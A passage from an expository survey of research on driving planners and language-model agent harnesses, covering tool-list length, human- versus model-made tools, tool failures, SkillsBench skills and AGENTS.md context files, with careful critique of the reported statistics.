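PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast is correct at an accident, since crashed cars stay still. Better prediction would not have helped, because none of the planner's 15 proposals leads around the wreck. When other cars steer at the textbook planner, the problem is prediction instead. The planner can swerve or brake, but it does so to avoid a collision it has wrongly predicted and fails to avoid the actual one.

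The two kinds of failure also have different consequences. When PDM-Closed lacked an action, it usually stopped or stayed in its lane, so in interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios it never reached the goal lane but caused no collisions. When a rule relied on a false forecast, the car could drive into a crash. Work zones involve both kinds of failure, because PDM-Closed can't change lanes and treats the lane on the map as the one it should be in.

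Learned planners can in principle output any path, so they don't lack actions in the same way. But they have to learn when to use each action, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few accidents or unusual lane closures. Four of the five learned planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested scored 0 at accident sites. The fifth, DTPP, changed lanes in one scenario before it reached the crashed cars.

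More varied training data helps. In the work-zone study, PlanTF at first barely moved along its route. Training on scenes from one city raised its score across all 17 cities, and adding more cities raised it further, though most of the gain came from the first ten. With data from all 17, it roughly matched Diffusion Planner, which had never trained on work zones, but its score was still less than half of PDM-Closed's.

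## How many tools to give a language-model agent, and which

PDM-Closed stopped behind crashed cars because its developers had not given it a way to drive around them. Adding an action to a language-model agent is much easier, since a tool needs only some code and a short description, and many websites and programs already have the code. An agent can therefore end up with hundreds of tools, and researchers have begun to measure when this helps.

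### How a model calls a tool

A tool has a description and an implementation (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, *AT-AT*, 2026). The description gives the tool's name, required inputs and usage notes, and the implementation is the code that runs when the model calls the tool.

Suppose a phone company's support agent has a tool for looking up data usage. The harness puts the tool's description into the model's context, the text the model reads before each decision. When a customer reports that the internet has stopped working, the model writes the tool's name and the customer's line number in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool's code and adds the result to the context, such as "10 GB used of a 10 GB plan". The model then reads the result and decides what to do next.

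Every tool description takes up space in the context, even if the model never uses the tool. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical description at about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A hundred tools would use up about 20,000 tokens before the model had read the customer's question.

Each added tool is also another one the model could choose by mistake. A language model doesn't pick at random, so a useless tool should do less harm than a useless macro-action does in an exhaustive search. But some tools are very hard to tell apart. One collection that Repantis and colleagues tested includes functions called calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area.

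### How long the list should be

A harness with many tools can rank them by how well they match the request and show the model only the top few. A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool, but so is a longer list of random tools. Repantis and colleagues correct for this with a measure called bits-over-random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the list contained the right tool, and P_rand is the expected share for a random list of the same length. If one of N tools is right and the list contains K tools, P_rand is K/N.

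In a collection of 370 functions, the top 20 included the right one for 87.5 percent of requests, and the top 50 included it for 90.8 percent. The scores are

- top 20: log₂(0.875 ÷ 20/370) = log₂(16.2) = 4.0 bits
- top 50: log₂(0.908 ÷ 50/370) = log₂(6.7) = 2.7 bits

The shorter list's success rate was 16 times chance, and the longer list's was about 7 times chance. The 30 extra tools raised the success rate by 3.3 points, while adding 30 tools to a random list would have raised its rate by 8.1 points.

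The researchers then trained a small program to choose how many of the top-ranked tools to include for each request, rewarding it less for longer lists. Its lists included the right tool 90.3 percent of the time and averaged only 7.4 tools.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked one tool for each of 120 requests in a test of whether short lists help the model choose. The program was retrained for this test and now showed 2.2 tools on average.

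| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Model chose it when it was there | Right tool chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Sonnet chose more accurately from the shorter lists, but part of the difference arises because the third column covers only requests where the right tool was on the list, and the short lists omitted it for many of the harder requests. For the 78 of 120 requests where the right tool ranked first, Sonnet chose it 96.2 percent of the time from the short lists and 94.9 percent of the time from the lists of five.

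The difference was larger for the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth. Sonnet chose correctly 76.8 percent of the time when the short list contained the right tool, compared with 60.9 percent for the lists of five. But the short lists contained the right tool for only 62.3 percent of these requests, so Sonnet chose correctly in about 48 percent of them overall (0.623 × 0.768). For these requests, leaving out the right tool reduced accuracy more than the distraction of extra tools did.

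A fixed list of five always misses the right tool when it ranks sixth or lower. In a collection of 3,251 tools, the program found 16.7 percent of the right tools ranked sixth to twentieth, but the fixed list did better overall, at 64.7 percent to the program's 61.9 percent. The number of tools the program showed also depended heavily on the ranking method. On a third collection, it showed 81 of 100 candidates when the ranking used keyword matching and about two when the ranking compared meanings.

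These tests don't check whether the model fills in a tool's inputs correctly, or whether the tool then solves the problem.

### Human-made and model-made tools for websites

Web agents normally work by clicking and typing. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of also giving them tools. The study ran five models with and without tools in three existing systems, on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark in which images matter more.

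The systems differ in how many tools they have and where the tools come from. Hybrid-Agent uses more than 2,000 human-made functions that communicate directly with the websites' servers, an average of 437 per site. For SkillWeaver, GPT-4o practised on the sites and saved useful sequences of actions as functions, about 88 per site. For WALT, GPT-5-mini wrote only about eight tools per site, for basic jobs such as searching.

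The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks each model completed without tools and then with them.

| Model | Human-made tools (Hybrid-Agent) | Tools made by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | Tools made by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
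| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |

The human-made tools helped every model, by 12 to 20 points here and by 3 to 8 on VisualWebArena. The model-made tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues confirmed this by varying which model made the tools. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, GPT-5 completed 47.4 percent of tasks without tools, 39.5 percent with GPT-5-mini's tools and 48.2 percent with its own. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, completed 17.5 percent without tools, 27.2 percent with GPT-5-mini's tools and 29.8 percent with GPT-5's.

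The human-made functions bypass the web page, while the model-made ones mostly automate clicks and typing, so this comparison doesn't show that people write better tools than models do. A model with access to the same server functions might write equally good tools.

The systems also start from very different levels. GPT-5 did better in WALT without any tools (52.9 percent) than in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of them (49.9 percent). WALT shows the model screenshots and the original Hybrid-Agent doesn't, so the human-made tools may have partly made up for a poorer view of the page.

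A large share of SkillWeaver's tools were never used in any WebArena task. Many were long procedures for one specific purpose, such as search_and_mark_onsale. Lou and colleagues recommend providing tools for short, predictable operations that the model can combine, and leaving the model to make decisions that depend on the page. GPT-5 did benefit from SkillWeaver's procedures when it received them as written instructions that it could adapt or ignore.

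Agents generally use more tokens with tools than without them, especially Hybrid-Agent, which has a very large tool library. Hybrid-Agent also needed more steps per task with tools, because the model had to search for the right tool and read about it. Only WALT, which has about eight tools per site, needed fewer steps with tools.

### Document editing with and without tools

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and then reverse each edit. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so the researchers scored the result from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the original.

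Four GPT models edited a set of files both with and without tools. Without tools, they received all the files as text and wrote out the new versions. With tools, they could read files, write files and run code. After 20 edits, all four had damaged the files more when they used tools. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 without tools and 68.3 with them, while GPT 4.1 scored 49.5 without tools and 40.4 with them. Across the four models, scores were about 6 points lower on average with tools.

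This is surprising, because a program that changes one line can't damage the rest of the document. But the tasks excluded edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so most also required understanding the text. The models usually rewrote whole files even when they could have run code. They also read two to five times as many tokens with tools, and long contexts tend to make models less accurate.

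The tools added little to what the models could already do, since the models had the files either way. Hybrid-Agent, by contrast, had direct access to a website's server. Laban and colleagues note that their harness was basic, so a better one might reverse the result. GPT 5.4 used code for 45 percent of its edits and GPT 4.1 for 10 percent, which suggests that newer models make better use of such tools.

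### Combining tools with other components

A harness usually contains more than tools. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested five common components:

- tools
- planning, an instruction to divide the task into smaller goals
- memory, a set of notes that carries over from step to step
- structured reasoning, a format for working through the problem
- reflection, a prompt to check the work after each step

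Each of the five components can be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Liu tested all of them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how well its words match the correct answer. GSM8K consists of maths word problems, and its score is the fraction solved. Liu also ran some of the same tests with larger models.

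| Model and benchmark | Tools alone | Best combination | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HotpotQA, average of ten runs | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools alone) | 0.177 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 (tools, reasoning, reflection) | 0.24 |
| Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools, reflection) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

On HotpotQA, the small model did best with tools alone, and adding the other four components together made it worse. On GSM8K, it needed three components, and adding planning and memory cut its score by almost half. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences nearly disappeared.

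The highest-scoring of the 31 alternatives to the full set will usually beat it by luck, even if the components have no effect. The HotpotQA comparison is more reliable because Liu repeated it with new random seeds, and tools alone scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the first run but averaged 0.233 over all ten. That difference is almost as large as the one between tools alone and all five components, so the single-run results in the other rows deserve caution.

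The tool component was also the only one with a command for submitting an answer. This partly explains why no combination without that component scored above 0.10 on HotpotQA with the small model, and it makes tools look more valuable than they are.

Liu warns against adding components one at a time, claiming that on GSM8K, adding any single component to tools lowered the score, so a developer would have stopped with tools alone and missed the best combination. But in the paper's results, adding reflection raised the score from 0.22 to 0.33.

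All these tasks took at most four steps. Planning and memory can add little in so few steps but might help much more in a task that takes hours.

### Editing commands and the plain command line

Coding agents show how the value of purpose-built tools has changed over a longer period. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) introduced *SWE-agent*, a harness with special commands for working on code. They tested it on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from popular Python projects. A problem counts as solved if the project's tests pass after the agent's changes.

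A model can already do all this work from a Linux command line, or shell, but it is awkward. Changing a few lines is difficult, and the shell gives no feedback if the edit makes no sense. The developers therefore added commands for three jobs:

- Searching returns a summary of at most 50 matches, or a request for a narrower search.
- Viewing shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers.
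- Editing replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It rejects an edit that introduces certain errors, such as bad syntax, and explains the problem.

On 300 SWE-bench problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent with these commands and 11 percent with only the shell. Both versions included a worked demonstration. Removing it lowered the scores to 16.3 and 7.3 percent, so the shell-only agent relied on it more.

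Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |

The edit command contributed most. A search command that showed one match at a time, as ordinary code editors do, did worse than no special search command. A person looks at a few matches and stops, but the model went through all of them, which used up its budget.

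The same team later wrote a much smaller agent, mini-SWE-agent, with about 100 lines of Python at its core. Its only tool is the shell, according to SWE-agent's package page. The project's description, SWE-agent's *mini swe agent*, reports that it solves more than 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. The maintainers of SWE-bench now use it to compare language models, because with so little code around the model, the results depend mainly on the model itself.

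The jump from 18 to 74 percent does not show that removing the commands helped, because the models are years apart and SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of 500 problems that people have checked. A proper test would run the same current model once with the old commands and once with only the shell. The developers say the small agent works "nearly as well" as the large one, which suggests the commands may still help a little.

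Ravichandran and colleagues come closest to measuring the benefit of better tools for a more recent coding model. They used a program to improve the tools in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5. On problems not used in that process, the success rate rose from 49.3 to 51.4 percent on one benchmark and from 75.6 to 77.2 percent on another. These small gains came from improving existing tools, not from adding tools to a bare shell.

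Special editing commands probably help much less than they once did. Yang and colleagues designed them around GPT-4 Turbo's difficulties with the shell, and newer models seem to have fewer such difficulties. This fits Sutton's prediction that built-in help loses its value as general methods improve.

The same has not clearly happened on websites, where GPT-5 gained 13 points from human-made functions and the much weaker GPT-5-nano gained 12. This is probably because a shell already gives an agent full access to the code, while a browser gives only slow and indirect access to a site's data. A better model can learn to use a clumsy command line well, but it is still limited by how many records a website returns per click.

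### Improving tools from agents' records

Ravichandran and colleagues at Netflix also tried to automate improving tools. Their system, AT-AT, gives a coding agent the tools' code and records of past attempts at a set of tasks. The coding agent looks for recurring mistakes and edits the tools. This resembles how XCON's developers found missing rules, except that a program does the work.

One edit changed a phone company's data-usage tool. The tool had reported how much data a customer had used and the plan's limit, so the model had to work out whether any remained. The new version also reports the remaining amount.

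They tested the edited tools on simulated customer service with GPT-4.1, running each new task 30 times.

| Type of customer service | Original tools | Only descriptions edited | Descriptions and code edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Only the 7-point telecom gain from editing both parts was statistically significant. The airline gain was about as large but could be due to chance, because results varied widely between tasks.

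Editing only the descriptions did worse than the full version in all three cases, which suggests that a tool's output matters as well as its description. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the full version's instructions also included excerpts from the records, while the description-only version had to open the files to see any of them.

The improvements may also be specific to one model. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the process with five models, the average rose 1.7 points for airlines and 2.6 for retail, and fell 0.8 for telecom. None of these changes was significant.

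They also edited the descriptions of three sets of tools used at Netflix. With one set, the agent completed eight of eleven test tasks, up from six. With the other two, it completed as many as before, which for one set was none of five. The clearest benefit was a drop in tool calls of 24 to 33 percent across the three sets.

### Renamed, failing and missing tools

A tool that works in testing can later be renamed, stop responding or disappear. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, simulated tool failures on existing benchmarks. Depending on the failure, the agent had to try again, switch to an equivalent tool or recognise that the task had become impossible. Across seven models and ten groups of tasks, performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 points.

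Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives the model structured information during a task to help it recover from failures, which improved robustness on new retail tasks by 16.8 points without retraining. The other trains the model by reinforcement learning, which added 6.3 points without that information. They recommend combining the two.

Changing a tool's name can make a small model worse at choosing tools, even if the tool works as before. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes tests in which the names contained typos, consisted of random letters or belonged to other tools. The small models relied heavily on names when choosing a tool. The names people originally picked weren't always the best, so the paper proposes generating names that match what the model learned in training.

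An agent can also choose the right tool and then receive a misleading result. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered tool interfaces, user requests, tool outputs and running conditions in more than 15,000 test cases. Altered outputs caused the most trouble for the seven models tested.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. For each task, they removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted false information. They did this separately to the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation and the tools. On average, the models lost 21.8 percent of their normal score on one benchmark and 26.4 percent on the other.

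Altered procedures did the most harm on one benchmark and missing details in the user's request did the most on the other, so tools were not the weakest point on either. Scores also fell by very different amounts for models that normally perform similarly. On the first benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0.

In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues found that a false tool description lowered its success rate about four times as much as adding or removing a tool did. A call to a tool that no longer exists usually produces an error that warns the model, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the model gets no such warning. MYCIN's advice on cholera was also dangerous because it came without any sign that something was wrong.

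Tools can also reduce how far an agent's score falls when it loses another source of information. When Lou and colleagues removed GPT-5's screenshots in WALT, its score on the copy of Reddit fell by 9.7 points without tools and by 2.7 with them. But GPT-5 had scored lower with tools to begin with, so the two versions ended up almost equal, at 37.7 percent without tools and 36.8 percent with them. On a shop-management site, where tools had raised GPT-5's score, removing the screenshots lowered it by 6.0 points without tools and 7.1 with them, but the agent with tools still scored higher, at 50.0 percent to 46.2.

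## Written expert instructions for language-model agents

Tools give a language model new abilities. Developers can also write instructions describing how an expert would do a job, for the model to carry out with the tools it already has. These instructions resemble the rules of an expert system such as MYCIN, but MYCIN applied a rule whenever its conditions held, while a language model may misread, adapt or ignore an instruction.

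### Skills and context files

A skill covers one kind of task, in whatever project the task comes up. It is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, and it may also contain scripts, templates or reference documents. An invented skill for combining hospital data could look like this:

```
name: merge-lab-results
description: Use when combining blood-test results from several hospitals.

1. Check the units before merging. Some hospitals report glucose
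   in mg/dL and others in mmol/L.
2. Convert glucose to mmol/L by dividing the mg/dL value by 18.
3. If the unit is missing, leave the value out and list it in the report.
4. Run scripts/check_ranges.py and review every value it flags.
```

At first, the agent normally sees only the name and description of each installed skill. It loads the rest if it decides the skill fits the task.

A context file describes a single code repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Its usual name is AGENTS.md. The harness puts the whole file into the model's context, whatever the task is. An invented example:

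```
# Instructions for agents working on parcel-tracker

- Install packages with uv, not pip.
- Run the tests with: uv run pytest tests/unit
- Do not edit anything in generated/. Change schema.yaml
  and run "make generate" instead.
```

The first two lines save the agent a little searching. The third is more useful, because an agent that edited a generated file would see its change work, then lose it the next time someone ran the generator.

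Both forms spread quickly. In early 2026, more than 60,000 public repositories had a context file. By that spring, public collections listed about two million skills, with some duplicates between collections.

### SkillsBench

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including healthcare, finance and software engineering. Each task came with data files, a set of curated skills from the task's contributor, and a program that checks the result. The agent worked without skills, with the curated skills, or with a procedure it had to write itself before starting. The February version covers seven model-harness pairs and 7,308 runs.

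Curated skills raised the average success rate from 24.3 to 40.6 percent, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. In manufacturing, agents succeeded 1.0 percent of the time without skills and 42.9 percent with them. Li and colleagues think that models gain most in fields where their training data contains few written procedures, unlike programming, which has plenty of advice online.

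The team later expanded the benchmark. The table compares the February version with the latest one, in which Li and colleagues test newer models.

| | February 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Pairs of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Success without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Success with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average gain, in points | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Smallest and largest gain for a pair | 13.6 and 23.3 | 4.1 and 25.7 |
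| Gain in software engineering | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Tasks on which skills lowered the score | 16 | 13 |

Healthcare no longer appears as a separate field, and the largest gain is now 28.8 points, in natural science. Each field has 5 to 16 tasks, so one or two tasks can change its average greatly.

The average gain hardly changed even though the newer models were much better without skills. If Sutton's argument is right, built-in help should lose value as models improve, but these figures don't show that yet. They are weak evidence either way, because the tasks changed too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or data.

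Stronger models also have fewer failures left to fix, so Li and colleagues report the share of failures that skills removed:

g = (success with skills − success without) / (1 − success without)

For Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, this is (0.612 − 0.430) / 0.570, or about 32 percent. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex reached 37 percent, while the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reached 5 percent. A model probably needs a certain level of ability to carry out an expert's procedure at all. But ability is not the only factor, since Claude Opus 4.8, in a different harness, reached only 15.5 percent.

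How much skills help also depends on the harness. Without skills, Opus 4.7 scored 43.0 percent in Claude Code and 42.1 percent in OpenHands, an open-source harness. With the same skills, it scored 61.2 percent in Claude Code and 53.1 percent in OpenHands.

Skills can also make up for a smaller model. In the February tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 without them.

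### How far to trust the 16 points

Contributors had to write skills for a whole class of problems, and an automated check rejected skills that gave away a task's answer. However, the organisers also rejected tasks on which results did not differ measurably between conditions. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removes many tasks on which a skill would not have helped. The 16-point gain is therefore an average over tasks where skills matter, and the average gain on ordinary work is probably lower.

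Li and colleagues also note that skills add text to an agent's context, and that nobody tested agents with the same amount of irrelevant text. It would be surprising if random text produced a gain like the one in healthcare, but the comparison doesn't show which part of a skill improves performance.

The advice to keep skills short has mixed support. In the February version, tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points and tasks with four or more gained 5.9. In the latest version, the gains are 19.0 and 10.1. But different tasks come with different numbers of skills, so these figures don't show the effect of removing two skills from a task that has five. Tasks that call for many skills may be harder to help with.

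The results for length have the same weakness. Li and colleagues sorted the skills into four levels of detail. Exhaustive documentation did worst in both versions, lowering scores by 2.9 points in February and raising them by 0.7 in the latest version. The order of the other three levels changed completely. "Standard" skills came third in February, with a gain of 10.1 points, and first in the latest version, with a gain of 21.5. Exhaustive documentation seems to be a poor choice, but the data don't support a more exact rule about length.

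### Tasks on which skills did harm

Skills lowered the score on 16 of the 84 tasks in February. The largest drop was on a task about merging category trees, where the success rate fell by 39.3 percentage points. With seven pairs and five attempts each, that is about 14 of 35 runs, too many to attribute to chance.

No task in the latest version shows a comparable drop. The largest is 7.4 points, which occurs on two tasks, one about scheduling exams and one about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each task now has 54 runs per condition (18 pairs with three attempts each), so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs. Some of the 13 negative results are probably due to chance, because even a skill with no effect would score below zero about half the time.

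Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on these tasks and found plausible causes. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed. Others replaced a better method that the model would have used by default, or told the agent to use a solver (a program for optimisation problems) that the agent couldn't debug. In each case the skill's author had described one correct procedure without saying when it applies or what to do if it fails.

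### When the agent has to find the skill

In SkillsBench, someone has already picked the right skills for each task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that this makes the test too easy. One task asks on which days rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Together, they come close to a full solution. A flood task was among those that gained most in February, at 77.1 points.

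Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| How the agent gets its skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to load all the curated skills | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Has the curated skills and decides which to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
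| Searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain from skills shrank from 15.8 points to 4.7 when it had to search for them, although the right skills were still in the collection. Poor search results were part of the problem. In a separate test of search methods, the best one put 65.5 percent of the curated skills among its first five results, and a plain keyword search found 26.6 percent.

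Agents also ignored good skills that were available to them. When Claude could choose, it loaded all the curated skills in only 49 percent of runs, and in 31 percent when Liu and colleagues mixed in similar but unneeded ones. The unneeded skills lowered its success rate from 51.2 to 43.5 percent. But Li and colleagues report that finding skills is usually not the main obstacle in SkillsBench. They count a run if the agent opened any of the task's skills, not all of them, and opening one of three may not be enough. Still, Kimi already opened at least one skill in 86 percent of runs, and forcing it to load them didn't help, so reading a skill doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

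Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse with a collection that lacked the curated skills than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. That may be true, but the differences were only about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen. The evidence is stronger that general skills from the internet were almost no use on these tasks.

Skills were more useful on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude's success rate rose from 57.7 to 61.4 percent with skills it had found itself, and Kimi's rose from 46.6 to 50.6 percent, while Qwen's barely changed.

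Liu and colleagues then let each agent revise the skills it had found. The agent tried the task, judged which skills had helped and wrote a new set for that task. This raised Claude's score to 65.5 percent on Terminal-Bench, and from 40.1 to 48.2 percent on SkillsBench when the curated skills were in the collection. When they weren't, Claude gained nothing, so revising relevant skills helped but couldn't make up for missing knowledge. Some of the improvement may also come from having already attempted the task once, instead of from the better text.

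Agents in regular use may also have notes from earlier work, which most of these tests leave out. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a design that varies memory and access to skills separately, using tasks from materials science and biology.

### Skills that models write

Unlike skills written by experts, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores on SkillsBench. In the February version, the average fell by 1.3 points across the five pairs tested. The latest version gave three agents a dedicated program for writing skills, and their scores fell even more, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues found that agents often failed to open the skills they had written, spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, or confidently wrote incorrect instructions.

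These agents wrote their skills before attempting any tasks, so they could only write what they already knew. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) gives models more information. It tests four methods for generating skills, including one in which the model revises a skill after seeing how its attempt went, and one in which a teacher gives it feedback. Agents can't reliably solve any of the benchmark's tasks alone, but they can solve all of them with skills written by people.

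The generated skills reliably helped here, and the best method closed about 45 percent of the gap between no skill and a human-written one. For example, if an agent succeeded on 20 percent of tasks with no skill and 60 percent with human-written skills, the best generated skills would raise its success rate to about 38 percent. Using a stronger model to write the skills did not always help.

The benchmark includes a task only if a human-written skill solves it, which biases the comparison towards human-written skills. A fairer comparison would also include tasks on which the human-written skill fails. But the results of the two benchmarks are reasonably consistent. A model gains little from writing down what it already knows, and more from writing down what it has learned by attempting tasks.

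### The ETH Zurich study of context files

Software engineering gained least from skills in February, and context files are almost entirely about software. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four coding agents on two sets of tasks. The first was SWE-bench Lite, 300 of the SWE-bench problems, from projects that had no context files. The second was a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written their own context files.

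Each agent worked on the new tasks with no context file, with one that a model generated from the code, and with one written by the developers. Only the first two conditions were possible on SWE-bench Lite. The scoring works as in SWE-bench, and the table shows the percentage of the 138 new tasks that each agent solved.

| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
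| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Each agent attempted each task once, and the standard error of each rate is about 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. In total, the agents solved about 329 of 552 tasks without a file and 342 with the developers' files. With those files, Qwen3, the weakest model, solved 11 more tasks and Sonnet solved four fewer. On SWE-bench Lite, the model-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a point.

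Gloaguen and colleagues have summarised these results in several ways. In the abstract of the February version, they write that context files "tend to reduce" success, and on their group's website they write that the files "generally reduce" it. In their abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, they instead report "no improvement". Yet in the text of the February version, they credit developer-written files with a 4 percent increase, which matches the table if the increase is relative, since 62.0 is 4 percent more than 59.6. The rates in the table come from the latest version, which gives their standard errors, and "no improvement" describes them best. Saying that context files reduce success is misleading for the developers' files, since agents did slightly better with them than with no context file.

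The evidence on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks. Based on the costs in the paper, developer-written files raised it by about 19 percent on average, but by 42 percent for GPT-5.2, from 38 to 54 cents. Agents also took more steps. These increases are statistically significant.

The context files changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, the package installer from the invented example, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14 to 22 percent more reasoning tokens. But the agents didn't find the files they needed to change any sooner, even though most context files included a project overview.

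The experiment may understate what context files can do in practice. A model rewrote the descriptions of the new tasks to make them complete and precise, and the researchers found that such descriptions raise success by about 15 points on SWE-bench. A developer's one-line request leaves out more that a context file could supply. All the tasks also used Python, which models already handle well.

### Shorter runs in another study

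*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (January 2026) found that agents finished sooner with a context file. The average run time fell by 20 percent, from 163 to 130 seconds, and the median fell by 29 percent, from 99 to 70 seconds. The agents also wrote 20 percent fewer tokens on average.

Like the ETH study, this one used Codex agents, so using another company's harness doesn't by itself explain the difference. The projects, tasks and measures also differed. Seconds and written tokens are not equivalent to steps and dollars, because the dollar cost also includes the tokens an agent reads. In the January study, the median number of tokens read was about the same with and without the file. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) adds that the January study did not control for how the file reached the agent, and compares giving the agent the whole file with giving it a hint about where to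 look things up.

A context file can plausibly shorten or lengthen an agent's run. Giving the correct test command saves the agent several wrong guesses, but requiring a full test run after every change can add minutes. The average effect therefore depends on what the developers wrote. A shorter run is also no use if the code is wrong, and time and token counts don't measure correctness.

### What the model lacks and cannot look up

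Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation. To test this, they generated the files as before, then deleted all the documentation and examples and ran three of the agents again. Without the documentation, the model-written files improved results by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files. The improvement is small, but it fits the explanation that these files are redundant when agents can read the documentation itself.

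Many of SkillsBench's largest gains have a similar source. In the ten tasks that gained most, the skills supplied things an agent can't work out by thinking harder, such as the right data source, settings that an expert had already adjusted, and the exact file format the checking program requires. Part of the gain from the file format may come from learning what the test checks for, but real clients and government offices also reject files in the wrong format.

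The theory also predicts that skills should add little where the agent gets quick and informative feedback. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes an experiment by Chacko and colleagues in which skills made no significant difference across more than 120 hacking exercises. The command line reports each mistake at once, so an agent can correct itself without a guide. The survey says this proves that skills lose value in proportion to the feedback available, but that conclusion is far too strong. Success rates differed by up to 8.9 points between conditions, and a test that can't distinguish a difference that large from chance could easily have missed a useful effect.

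SkillsBench's gain of 18.9 points in cybersecurity seems to contradict it, but that average covers only seven tasks. One intrusion-detection task went from 0 to 81.5 percent. If that task counts as cybersecurity, it accounts for 11.6 of the 18.9 points.

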